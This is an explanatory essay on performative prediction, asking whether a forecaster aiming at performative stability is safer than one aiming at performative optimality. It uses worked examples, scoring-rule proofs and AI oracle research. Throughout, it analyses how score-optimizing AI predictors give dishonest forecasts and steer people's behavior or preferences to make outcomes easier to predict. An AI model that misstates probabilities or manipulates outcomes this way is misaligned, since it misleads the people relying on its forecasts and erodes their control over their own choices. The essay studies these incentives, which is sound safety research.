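# Is a predictor safer if it aims at performative stability instead of performative optimality?

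## Two aims for a predictor that changes what it predicts

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. When a trusted newspaper reports that a bank will probably suffer a run, some depositors read the report and withdraw their money, which makes the run more likely. The influence can also work against the prediction, as when a navigation service shows a road as clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. Credit scores, crime maps, stock-price forecasts and video recommendations can all influence outcomes in these ways. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologise" carries out an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

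Anyone training a predictor that influences what it predicts has to choose between two aims. The first, performative stability, is for the predictor to be right about the world that its own prediction produces. The second, performative optimality, is for it to pick whichever prediction scores best once its influence on the world is counted. The two aims are the same for a predictor without influence, but they can favor very different predictions when the influence is large. Some AI safety researchers hold that stability is the safer aim.

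Economists encountered the underlying problem first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would fail because it would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, and showed that a public prediction can still come true. Herbert Simon, who was working on election forecasts, showed the same at about the same time. Both results require only that the outcome depend continuously on the prediction.

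Simon's argument can be shown on a graph with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Any continuous curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction that caused it. So at least one prediction would come true if published. The argument doesn't show how a forecaster would find such a prediction, or whether a forecaster rewarded for a good score would want to publish it.

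### Stability and optimality defined

Machine learning researchers took up the question much later, in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first version 2020). *Performative Prediction* starts with the example of a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will default. The bank charges applicants who look risky a high interest rate, which itself makes them more likely to default. The data the bank later collects therefore depend on the model it used.

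To write this down, let θ stand for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) is the data that the world produces once the model with parameters θ is in use. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of the model θ on data from the distribution D, where a lower loss means better predictions. Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D) and treats D as given. Here the natural measure of performance is the performative risk, a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

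PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this model produces, with those data held fixed:

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ

In the search for an optimum, θ varies in both slots, so a candidate can score best by fitting the data well or by producing data that are easy to fit. Under stability, the second slot is fixed while candidates are compared, so only their fit to the data matters.

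Neither performative stability nor performative optimality implies the other in general. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin-flip example. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's built-in bias and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The model forecasts ½ + θX and is scored by squared error. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). They agree only if ε is zero.

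Stable models are attractive in practice because people can find them without trying. A company that notices its model drifting out of date will usually retrain it on the data that resulted from using the last version. A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with some minimum curvature γ) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The response is weak enough if ε < γ/β, where ε now bounds how far the data shift per unit of change in the parameters and β bounds how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. No stable forecast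 exists in this case, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. A developer can test for stability by deploying the model, collecting data, and seeing whether any other model fits those data better. Testing for optimality would require knowing what data every rival model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason, since the data collected after deployment never contradict the model, even though another model may well have a lower loss if deployed.

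The choice between the two aims can matter more when the predictor has a stronger influence on the world. Perdomo and colleagues show that, with a strongly convex loss, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the data. If the predictor barely changes the world, ε is small and the two aims lead to nearly the same model. Without such conditions, this closeness is not guaranteed. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites earlier constructions in which the stable solution has the highest performative risk of all, and lists finding natural settings where stability and optimality coincide as an open problem.

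### The case of a single forecast

Most of the safety discussion uses a simpler version in which the predictor announces one probability for one yes-or-no event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) presents this version as a special case of the framework above. The forecast p replaces the parameters, and a reaction function f replaces the distribution map, where f(p) is the probability of the event after p is announced. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it matches the event's probability once announced.

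One more ingredient is the scoring rule, which pays the predictor a score S(p, 1) if the event happens and S(p, 0) if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)

A scoring rule is strictly proper if S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q, so forecasting the true probability q earns a higher expected score than any other forecast p. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that its negative is the loss used to train large language models. The squared error, or Brier loss, is also strictly proper. But the definition holds q fixed while p varies, so the guarantee applies only when the forecast cannot affect the event.

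A forecast p* is stable if it earns the best expected score against the probability f(p*) that it brings about, with that probability held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, and the proof, from Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, takes two lines:

- If f(p*) = p*, then S(p, f(p*)) = S(p, p*), which is highest at p = p*, so p* is stable.
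- If p* is stable, it maximises S(p, f(p*)) over p, and the only forecast that does so is f(p*) itself, so p* = f(p*).

For a single forecast, then, "stable" and "true once announced" mean the same thing. This depends on the predictor being able to announce any probability. A large model with a limited set of parameters can be stable and still predict badly, because stability only requires the best fit that kind of model can achieve.

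### A worked example

Take a fundraising campaign whose donors prefer to back a winner. A widely trusted forecaster announces the probability p that the campaign will reach its target, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p

so that every ten points on the forecast add four points to the campaign's chances. The numbers in this example are plain arithmetic on an invented case. The function belongs to the family that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their simulations, and it is also the coin of Perdomo and colleagues with μ = 0.06, ε = 0.4 and X = 1.

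Setting f(p) = p gives 0.6p = 0.36, so the only fixed point is 60%. If the predictor announces 60%, the campaign does have a 60% chance.

Now score the forecaster by squared error and let it count its influence. The expected loss of a forecast p, when the event has probability f(p), splits into two parts:

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. The second is the loss that even a perfectly accurate forecaster has because the event is uncertain. It is largest when the event's probability is 50% and shrinks as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Substituting f gives a total of 0.36 − 0.32p + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0.8.

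| Forecast announced | Chance of the event afterwards | Penalty for inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

The optimal forecast is 80%, although the event then has a 68% chance. Overstating the probability by twelve points adds 0.0144 to the expected loss, but it also moves the event's probability further from 50%, which reduces the loss by 0.0224. The expected loss falls from 0.240 to 0.232. The last row shows that a forecast of 100%, which gives the event a 76% chance, has the same expected loss as the accurate forecast of 60%.

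*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld, 2022) compares the forecaster to a trader who has bought many securities that pay out if the event happens. The trader may gain by buying one more at a slightly bad price if the purchase makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the securities the trader already holds.

Retraining instead moves the forecast toward 60%. Suppose the forecaster starts at 90%. The event then happens 72% of the time, so a refit to those data announces 72%. That announcement lowers the chance to 64.8%, which the next refit announces, and the one after that announces 61.9%. The distance from 60% shrinks by a factor of 0.4 each round. A forecaster that starts at the optimal 80% also moves toward 60%, because the event then happens 68% of the time and the first refit announces 68%.

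The distortion grows quickly with the forecast's influence. For this family of reaction functions, suppose each point announced adds α points to the event's probability, with α below one half. The optimal forecast is then (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) times as far from 50% as the honest one, until it hits 0 or 100%. If the honest forecast is 60%, the optimal forecast is 61.25% when α is 0.1, 65% when α is 0.25, and the 80% shown in the table when α is 0.4. A different scoring rule would change these figures without removing the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, and any honest answer strictly between 0 and 100%, there is some reaction function whose only fixed point is that answer and under which a false forecast scores better.

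The example has a single fixed point because the world damps the forecast's influence. Other reaction functions have several fixed points, as can happen with the newspaper and the bank run, which raises the separate problem of what determines which one is reached.

### Where the safety question came from

Machine-learning researchers saw the optimum as the natural goal. Kehrenberg and colleagues still call it typically more desirable than a stable point because it has the lowest possible risk, and they treat stability as the easier target. A bank that wants its loans to perform as predicted has no obvious reason to object to a lower loss.

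The doubt about optimality came from a different group, people who worked on AI oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. The hope was that this restriction would make a very capable system safer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that such a system can still affect the world through its answers. They write that the worst questions to ask are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it, because the oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

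Their own remedy was to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads, so that it predicts what would happen if its answer went unread. They tried this on fictional companies whose profit rises when the oracle predicts a high one. If a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. Such an oracle gains nothing by influencing investors, but its published forecast is wrong. To come true once published, the forecast would have to be 10.5 (calculated from the experiment's formula).

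Oesterheld and colleagues brought the two lines of work together. Oracle researchers had mostly tried to eliminate predictions' influence on events, while the performative-prediction literature had mostly asked how to lower the loss. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues knew, nobody had connected performative stability with honesty before. Research on the subject continues in two papers from June 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. Both deal with predictors that could lower their loss by shaping events, in connection with plans for AI systems that predict without pursuing goals.

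### What "safer" can mean

People who call a stable predictor safer may mean that it is honest, that it has no incentive to steer, or that it leads to a harmless outcome. These properties are easy to confuse because the 60% forecast in the example seems to have all three.

A forecast is honest if it equals the probability that the predictor assigns to the event after taking its own announcement into account. If the predictor also has the correct reaction function, an honest forecast is a fixed point and is accurate. A predictor with a mistaken model of how people will react can be honest and wrong. Honesty matters to the reader because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, nobody can draw a useful conclusion from a forecast that may differ from the real probability by an unknown amount. For example, a donor who takes the 80% forecast at face value will have an estimate that is off by twelve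 points.

The absence of an incentive to steer concerns how the predictor arrives at its forecast. Steering means lowering the loss by changing the outcome instead of by describing it better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner isolate it with an identity. If a model φ is now in use and θ replaces it, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well θ fits the world as it stands, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in loss that results from θ's effect on the world. In the campaign example, suppose the forecaster goes from 60% to 80%. If the chance stayed at 60%, the expected loss would rise from 0.240 to 0.280. The bracket contributes −0.048, which brings the total to 0.232, so all of the improvement comes from steering. Hudson and Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores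 the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict.

We can't identify this property from a forecast alone. If the reaction function is instead f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, the only fixed point is 50%. The optimal forecast is also 50% (again by arithmetic), because at that point the incentive to make the event more predictable vanishes. A predictor that accounts for all the effects of its announcement would therefore publish the same number as one that ignores them. Stability is a property of the forecast, but whether the predictor had a reason to steer depends on how training or reasoning produced that forecast, so an argument connecting the two needs further premises.

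Neither the accuracy of a forecast nor the motive behind it determines whether the outcome is harmless. Someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes that people will heed its warnings and thereby make them false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls such warnings self-negating prophecies. Oesterheld and colleagues concede that their analysis takes a "simplistic view of safety", in which incentives to predict honestly are good and all others are problematic, but a false forecast can do more good than a true one. If the campaign is for a good cause, the false forecast of 80% raises the chance of success to 68%, compared with 60% under the true forecast. If the event is instead a bank run with the same reaction function, the honest forecast of 60% comes with a 60% chance of a run, while falsely announcing no risk would have left the chance at 36%.

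## The case that a stable predictor has no reason to steer

The safety argument for stability starts from the slope of the loss. Training adjusts a predictor in whatever direction lowers its loss, so the slope at a given forecast determines which way training will move it. Take the squared-error (Brier) loss and a forecast p that gives the event the probability f(p). The expected loss is p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p), and its slope is

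2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

where f′(p) is the rate at which the event's probability rises as the forecast rises.

The first term, the describing term, would exist even if the forecast had no influence. It is positive when the forecast is too high and negative when the forecast is too low, so training on this term moves the forecast toward the truth. The second term, the steering term, exists only because the forecast changes the event.

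If announcing a higher probability raises the true probability, f′(p) is positive, so the steering term is negative above 50% and positive below it. Training moves against the slope, so this term pushes a forecast of 60% up and a forecast of 40% down, toward certainty. In the fundraising example, the other term is zero at the honest forecast of 60%, and the two terms cancel only at 80%. If announcing a higher probability lowers the true one, as with traffic forecasts, the steering term changes sign and pushes the forecast toward 50%.

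The squared error isn't special here. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the same split for every differentiable proper scoring rule. Such a rule comes from a convex function G(p), the expected score of an honest forecast p, whose slope is g(p). The slope of the predictor's expected score is then

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

with a describing term followed by a steering term. (The signs are reversed because a predictor raises its score but lowers its loss.) For the logarithmic score, g(p) is the log-odds of the forecast. That is zero at 50% and grows toward certainty, so the pull has the same direction. Solving the fundraising example numerically with this score gives an optimal forecast of about 73%, for an event that then has a 65% chance.

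### What a stop-gradient removes

Treutlein and Hudson apply a stop-gradient to f(p), which means that training holds the event's probability constant at its current value when computing the slope. The steering term disappears, leaving 2(p − f(p)). This is zero only where f(p) = p, so training can settle only at a fixed point.

The forecast still influences the event, and the next round of training uses the event's new probability. But training no longer favors one forecast over another because of the effects each would have.

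Ordinary supervised training already leaves out the steering term. Suppose the forecaster announces an 80% chance that the campaign will succeed, and it then succeeds 68% of the time. After a success, the loss is (p − 1)² and its slope at 0.8 is −0.4. After a failure, the loss is p² and its slope is 1.6. The average slope is 0.68 × (−0.4) + 0.32 × 1.6 = 0.24, which is the describing term. Each update treats the recorded outcome as fixed, so the slope doesn't include the forecast's effect on outcomes. A method that tries different forecasts and compares their scores, as many forms of reinforcement learning do, would pick up the steering term and move toward the optimum.

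Treutlein and Hudson also describe reasoning that could produce stable forecasts inside a predictor. They imagine a game between two of its parts. One part chooses the forecast p to match a belief q, while the other sets q to f(p), the event's probability given the forecast. At equilibrium, neither part can do better by changing only its own choice. This happens exactly when p = q = f(p), so the equilibria are the fixed points, and a stable predictor treats the event's probability as something to match. If the forecasting part instead moves first and anticipates how the belief will respond, it treats the probability as something it can choose and makes the optimal forecast.

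Philosophers draw a version of this distinction in epistemic decision theory, the study of what it is rational to believe when beliefs affect the facts. According to Treutlein and Hudson, a causal theory discussed by Hilary Greaves in 2013 would recommend the game's equilibria, while an evidential theory would recommend the optimum.

Stability can also come from how a developer measures success over many rounds. Regret is the gap between a predictor's total score and the score of the best rival. If rivals are scored on the outcomes that the predictor's forecasts produced, they can beat it only by describing those outcomes better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under continuity and boundedness conditions, that average regret falls to zero if and only if average inaccuracy does. The forecasts may still keep switching between fixed points. If each rival were instead scored on the outcomes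 that its own forecasts would have caused, average regret would fall to zero only for predictors that approach the optimum.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends the link between low regret and stability. Its theorem gives a generalized form of stability without any assumption about how people respond to predictions, and it also applies when earlier deployments still affect the data. Stability can therefore be achieved in many situations where simple retraining is not guaranteed to converge, although in a looser sense than a single forecast that comes true.

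### Why its proponents expect it to be safer

Treutlein and Hudson prefer stop-gradient predictors partly because their forecasts are honest, which gives people better information for decisions. Because the forecasts are honest, a developer could also take the precaution of restricting the predictor to questions that have only one fixed point and making sure that this point is safe. This precaution would fail with an optimal predictor, which may announce something other than the fixed point even when there is only one. A reply to a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes the case of a unique fixed point as "probably also safer", because worries about self-fulfilling prophecies apply less to it.

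Their other reason concerns questions with several fixed points. Even if an optimal predictor had to be honest, it would rank the fixed points by score, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it would never choose one that lies between others. In their bank-run example, the newspaper's forecast would come true at 10%, 60% or 90%. With squared error, the expected loss is 0.09 at 10% and at 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. The predictor would therefore avoid 60%, but would be indifferent between 10%, where the bank is probably safe, and 90%, where it will probably fail. A stop-gradient predictor doesn't rank the fixed points, and which one it reaches depends on where training started and on the details of the procedure.

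Nobody wants predictability for its own sake. Treutlein and Hudson appeal to the usual worry that the harder a capable system pursues a goal that differs from what people want, the more it may sacrifice. A fixed point reached by accident may be bad, but it wasn't selected for predictability, which has nothing to do with human welfare.

Oesterheld and colleagues expect this safety benefit only if there is a unique safe fixed point, or if a fixed point picked at random is likely to be safe. They think the safest oracles would predict only things that they can't influence. They also warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient might still optimize outcomes in order to find a fixed point. A model trained on the right signal may optimize for something else on new questions, and an outer process such as a search over training settings can bring the steering incentive back. In the main text of the published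 paper, they write that such a model "could be safer", but in the appendix they make the stronger claim that it "would likely be safer".

### How far optimal forecasts stray from the truth

The case for stability depends on optimal forecasts often not being honest. At a fixed point the describing term is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 100% can be optimal only if the steering term is also zero. For squared error, this requires the forecast to be exactly 50% or to have no marginal influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the probability of an optimal fixed point in this range is zero if the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution. Their theorem excludes forecasts of exactly 0 or 100%, which can be both optimal and accurate.

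The size of the error follows from setting the slope of the Brier loss to zero:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The forecast overstates the probability by the strength of its influence times its distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by one point raises the event's probability by 0.2 points, the forecast can be off by as much as 10 points. Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations in which the probability responded linearly to the forecast. The maximum error matched their theoretical bound until the influence reached 0.5, where the bound is 25 points. Beyond that, the maximum error falls because the event's probability follows the forecast more closely.

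The logarithmic score has a lower ceiling, about 4.5 points for an influence of 0.2 (converted from the bound in the paper's appendix). It also prevents some of the worst errors about rare events. Suppose the reaction function is f(p) = 0.03 + 0.4p, so the honest forecast is 5%. Under squared error, the optimal forecast is 0%, even though the event then has a 3% chance. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0% would risk an infinite penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues plot the errors on a log-odds scale and show that optimal forecasts still misjudge the odds considerably near 0% and 100%.

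They also simulated events with five possible outcomes, scored by a quadratic rule equivalent to squared error. For each case, they generated a random matrix that turned the five announced probabilities into five true ones, then computed the optimal forecast and the fixed point. They started with 1,000 cases and dropped 52 that took longer than 120 seconds, which left 948.

| Result across 948 cases | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
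|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the optimal forecast to the probabilities it produces | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the optimal forecast to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. A forecast that wrongly moves seven percentage points from one outcome to another is off by about 0.1, and one that moves nearly eleven is off by about 0.15. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from a uniform distribution (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31).

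The simulated forecasters were very influential. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues report implies an average influence of about 0.56, meaning that the true probabilities moved more than half as far as the forecast in the most responsive direction. Few real forecasters have that much influence over what they forecast, so the averages aren't good estimates for them. The simulations do show that when forecasters are this influential, errors of several points are typical and don't require unusual reaction functions.

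### Whether a better scoring rule would do the same job

A designer might try to keep optimality as the aim by choosing a scoring rule that makes optimal forecasts honest. For two outcomes, this nearly works. Under a general scoring rule, the error of an optimal forecast is f′(p)·g(p)/g′(p), so the designer needs g to be small compared with its slope. With the exponential function g(p) = e^(Kp), the error is f′(p)/K at every p, and a large enough K makes it as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule of this kind to prove that, for any limit on the predictor's influence and any margin of error, some scoring rule keeps every optimal forecast within that margin of the truth.

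The drawback of the exponential rule is that it makes the stakes very uneven. Suppose the influence is 0.4 and no forecast may be off by more than one percentage point. Then K must be 40, and the same misreport lowers the predictor's expected score almost 800 times as much when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50% (calculated from the exponential rule). If the permitted error is half a point, the ratio exceeds 600,000. A human expert would have millions of dollars at stake on some questions and a few cents on others, while an AI model trained this way might learn to predict well near 67% and badly near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this problem, because the ratio between the largest and smallest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

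The exponential rule also leaves the predictor with a reason to steer. An honest forecast of 90% scores higher under this rule than an honest forecast of 10%, so a predictor choosing among several fixed points would pick the one that makes the event most likely. Its forecast would be almost perfectly accurate even though it had chosen the outcome to raise its score.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given strength of influence. With two outcomes, a false forecast can only be too high or too low, and the rule can penalize both. A third outcome lets the forecaster move between forecasts that would earn the same score if they were honest. For any proper scoring rule, the proof constructs a world in which such a misreport pushes the true probabilities toward a region with higher scores.

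The practical importance of this theorem is harder to judge. When the influence is weak, the proof shows only that the error must be at least about 0.013 times the influence, though the true minimum may be higher. So the theorem shows that no scoring rule can remove the error entirely, but it leaves open whether one could make the error tolerably small on the questions people care about. A stop-gradient makes the search for such a rule unnecessary, because with it, the only stable forecasts under any strictly proper scoring rule are the fixed points.

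### What minimizing performative risk does to binary outcomes

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev et al., 2025) compares an optimal predictor with a naive one, which announces the average of the last data it saw, as ordinary retraining does. The paper measures each predictor's accuracy by its bias, the gap between the forecast and the event's true probability. It measures each predictor's effect on the world by the shift, which is how far that probability moves from where it would be if nobody reacted to forecasts.

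Their results depend on the direction of the feedback. In one of their examples, the feedback is positive because a drug works better when patients believe in it. Suppose the drug would cure 70% of patients if the forecast had no effect, and the announced cure rate has one quarter of the weight in the actual cure rate. By their formulas, the optimal predictor announces 80%, and the drug then cures 72.5%. The naive predictor announces 70% and the drug cures 70%, so the predictor's bias and shift are both zero. If the weight is one half or more, the optimal predictor announces 100% even for a drug that would otherwise cure only 51%.

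The comparison is less favorable to the naive predictor when feedback is negative. Suppose one of two roads would be quieter 80% of the time, but drivers respond to forecasts with a weight of 0.4 in the opposite direction. The naive predictor first forecasts 80%, but the road is then quieter only 56% of the time. Retraining eventually brings its forecast to 62.9%, which matches the true figure. The optimal predictor forecasts 60%, and the true figure is 64%. Once both have settled, the naive predictor's forecast is closer to the true figure, but it has moved the traffic slightly further from the original 80%. Tsoy and colleagues prove that this holds in general for negative feedback in their model, as long as the optimal forecasts stay away from the extremes.

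A stable predictor can change the world more than an optimal one does, even though it gains nothing from the change. Anyone who measures safety by the size of a predictor's influence would therefore sometimes prefer the optimal predictor.

The incentive to steer also depends on timing. Tsoy and colleagues consider a service that updates its forecasts before people have had time to react to the last ones. If the predictor minimizes only its current loss, its optimal forecast is unbiased, because the forecast can't affect the event on which it is scored. If it also counts the next period's loss, it will distort its first forecast to make later events more predictable, even though this raises its initial loss. Its final forecast is unbiased because there is no later period to influence.

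The analysis covers only yes-or-no events and linear reactions, and in the main results the predictor knows exactly how people will respond. Tsoy and colleagues argue that weak influence is roughly linear anyway, and that the trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty exists for many other distributions. When they simulated predictors that had to learn the reactions from data, the forecasts quickly approached the theoretical values.

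### Learning, steering, and people's preferences

A company's gain from steering, beyond what it gains from ordinary learning, depends on its performative power, which is Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's term for how far it could change people's data by changing its algorithm. Under suitable conditions, this power limits how much worse a model fitted to current data can do than the optimum. A forecaster with no performative power has nothing to gain from steering, whether it aims at stability or optimality. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two platforms with interchangeable services have none.

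So a stop-gradient matters most for a powerful predictor, and some of the most powerful ones predict what people will choose. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann explains why steering those people is objectionable. Ammann accepts that human values change throughout life, but considers a change illegitimate if it seriously impedes people's ability to determine for themselves how their values develop and to correct the course. A video platform that shifts its viewers' tastes through the order of its recommendations gives them no meaningful part in that change.

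Ammann adds that a predictor does better when people are more predictable, which creates pressure toward simpler, more uniform or more polarized preferences. Her example is an AI assistant that improves its predictions by narrowing someone's tastes until they always order a burger and fries. This requires no malice, and the person may be satisfied with every meal, but they have lost interests they might otherwise have explored.

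A researcher commenting on the essay objected that recommender systems don't necessarily make people predictable. Most of them choose the item most likely to get a click now, and clickbait can make someone's later behavior less predictable. The commenter distinguished accidental influence, which a system has without gaining from it, from incentivized influence, which arises because it serves the objective the system is optimizing. If viewing habits grew more alike under a short-sighted recommender, that would be accidental influence. The commenter expected incentivized influence mainly from systems trained on long-term objectives, which reward them for moving people into states that produce high scores later.

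A stop-gradient targets incentivized influence and leaves accidental influence in place, as with the naive traffic predictor. Ammann largely accepted the objection, but replied that whether influence counts as incentivized depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimizer. A recommender may have no incentive to make its users more alike, while the company that runs it profits if they become so. The stop-gradient would then apply to only one part of a larger process that does steer.

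### Which kind of safety the argument supports

The argument for a stable predictor is strongest when the concern is honesty. When a forecast influences the outcome, the optimal forecast is almost always dishonest. Choosing a better scoring rule either has drawbacks or, with more than two outcomes, doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who needs to rely on the forecast number therefore has a good reason to prefer the stable forecast.

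The claim that the predictor has no reason to steer depends on the route by which it arrives at a fixed point. A stop-gradient removes the steering term from the training signal, but other routes may not. Suppose a developer takes stability as an explicit target and penalizes the squared gap between the forecast and the truth, (p − f(p))², without a stop-gradient. The slope of this penalty is

2(p − f(p))(1 − f′(p))

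and it contains f′(p), so the predictor's influence enters the calculation again. Training would still favor fixed points, because the penalty is zero there. Yet a predictor that also chose the wording of its report could lower the penalty by finding words that make readers behave as forecast. This is the kind of outcome optimization that Treutlein and Hudson warn about.

Even with a stop-gradient, the argument is about what training rewards. Whether the trained predictor reasons the same way about a new question has to be tested empirically, because it can't be calculated from the slope.

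The argument doesn't show that stable forecasts lead to better outcomes, since a false forecast can do more good than a true one. But any good that an optimal forecast does depends on where the honest forecast happens to lie. With positive feedback, an optimal predictor makes likely events more likely and unlikely events less likely, whether or not anyone wants them to happen. If the event with the honest forecast of 5% is a disaster, the false forecast of 0% reduces its chance to 3%. If the honest forecast of the disaster were 60%, the same incentive would make it more likely.

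## The case that accurate, stable predictions can still do harm

A stable forecast matches the outcome that follows it, but it can match a bad outcome as closely as a good one. A thought experiment from the literature on AI oracles shows how bad the outcome of an accurate prediction can be.

A donor is willing to give a charity up to £2 million and has already written a check for £1 million. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict how much it will receive, and will then replace the check with one for £1 less than whatever the charity predicts.

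If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it gets £999,999. If it then predicts £999,999, it gets £999,998. The only prediction that comes true is zero, because the donor can't give less than nothing. A charity that retrained its forecast after every donation would get £1 less each time and reach zero after a million donations.

Suppose the donor adds £1 instead of subtracting it. The only accurate prediction is then £2 million, and the charity gets all of it. The two donors have the same means, wrote the same first check and react in almost the same way, yet their stable forecasts are £2 million apart. The size of the adjustment doesn't affect the stable forecast. If the donor subtracted a penny instead of £1, it would still be zero, though retraining would take longer to reach it. The first check doesn't affect it either, nor do the facts a forecaster would normally study, such as how generous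 the donor is.

This happens because the donor follows the forecast pound for pound. In the linear family f(p) = c + αp, where α is the forecast's influence, the fixed point is c/(1 − α). A one-point change in the background facts c therefore moves the fixed point by 1/(1 − α) points, which is 1.7 points at the fundraising example's influence of 0.4 and 10 points at 0.9. As the influence approaches one, tiny differences in how people react can move the stable forecast across the whole range.

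Few real donors behave like this. Donations usually come from considered decisions and limited budgets, so an accurate public forecast will tend to be close to what would have happened anyway. The exception is a forecast that suggests a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company worth £1 million that makes £100,000 a year in profit asks a capable AI system to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that serious trouble is ahead and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If the answer is £10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much, cancel everything else and put all the money into it, and that forecast might come true as well.

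A commenter objected that a simple predictor would never make such forecasts, because its past data contains nothing like them. The reply was that the predictor could gradually learn to make them, since even ordinary forecasts change people's behavior a little.

### How retraining can reach the highest loss

In the donor example, the charity suffers even though the forecast is as accurate as it could be. A stable model can also have the highest performative risk of any available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with a small example.

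The model is a single number θ, and using it produces a single data value z = εθ, where ε is the strength of its influence. The loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ²

where β and γ are the constants from the convergence condition for retraining. Retraining holds z fixed and picks the θ with the lowest loss, which is (βε/γ) times the old θ. If ε < γ/β, each round therefore brings the model closer to zero, the only stable point. Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk:

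PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

If ε > γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and the performative risk is highest at zero. So when the influence ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the worst possible model. When ε is below γ/(2β), the same point is the best possible model.

The table shows the first few rounds for β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, starting from θ = 1 (calculated from the formulas).

| Model in use | Data it produces | Its actual loss | Model chosen by the refit | Loss expected from the refit |
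|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.750 | −0.250 | 0.750 | −0.281 |
| 0.750 | 0.563 | −0.141 | 0.563 | −0.158 |
| 0.563 | 0.422 | −0.079 | 0.422 | −0.089 |
| 0.422 | 0.316 | −0.044 | 0.316 | −0.050 |

Every refit looks like an improvement on the data at hand. The developer expects the loss to fall from −0.250 to −0.281, but once the new model is in use, the data change and the loss rises to −0.141. The gap between the stable model and the optimum grows with θ's permitted range, so it can be arbitrarily large. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, 2Lε/γ, is uninformative here because L grows with the same range, making the bound larger than the distance from zero to any permitted model.

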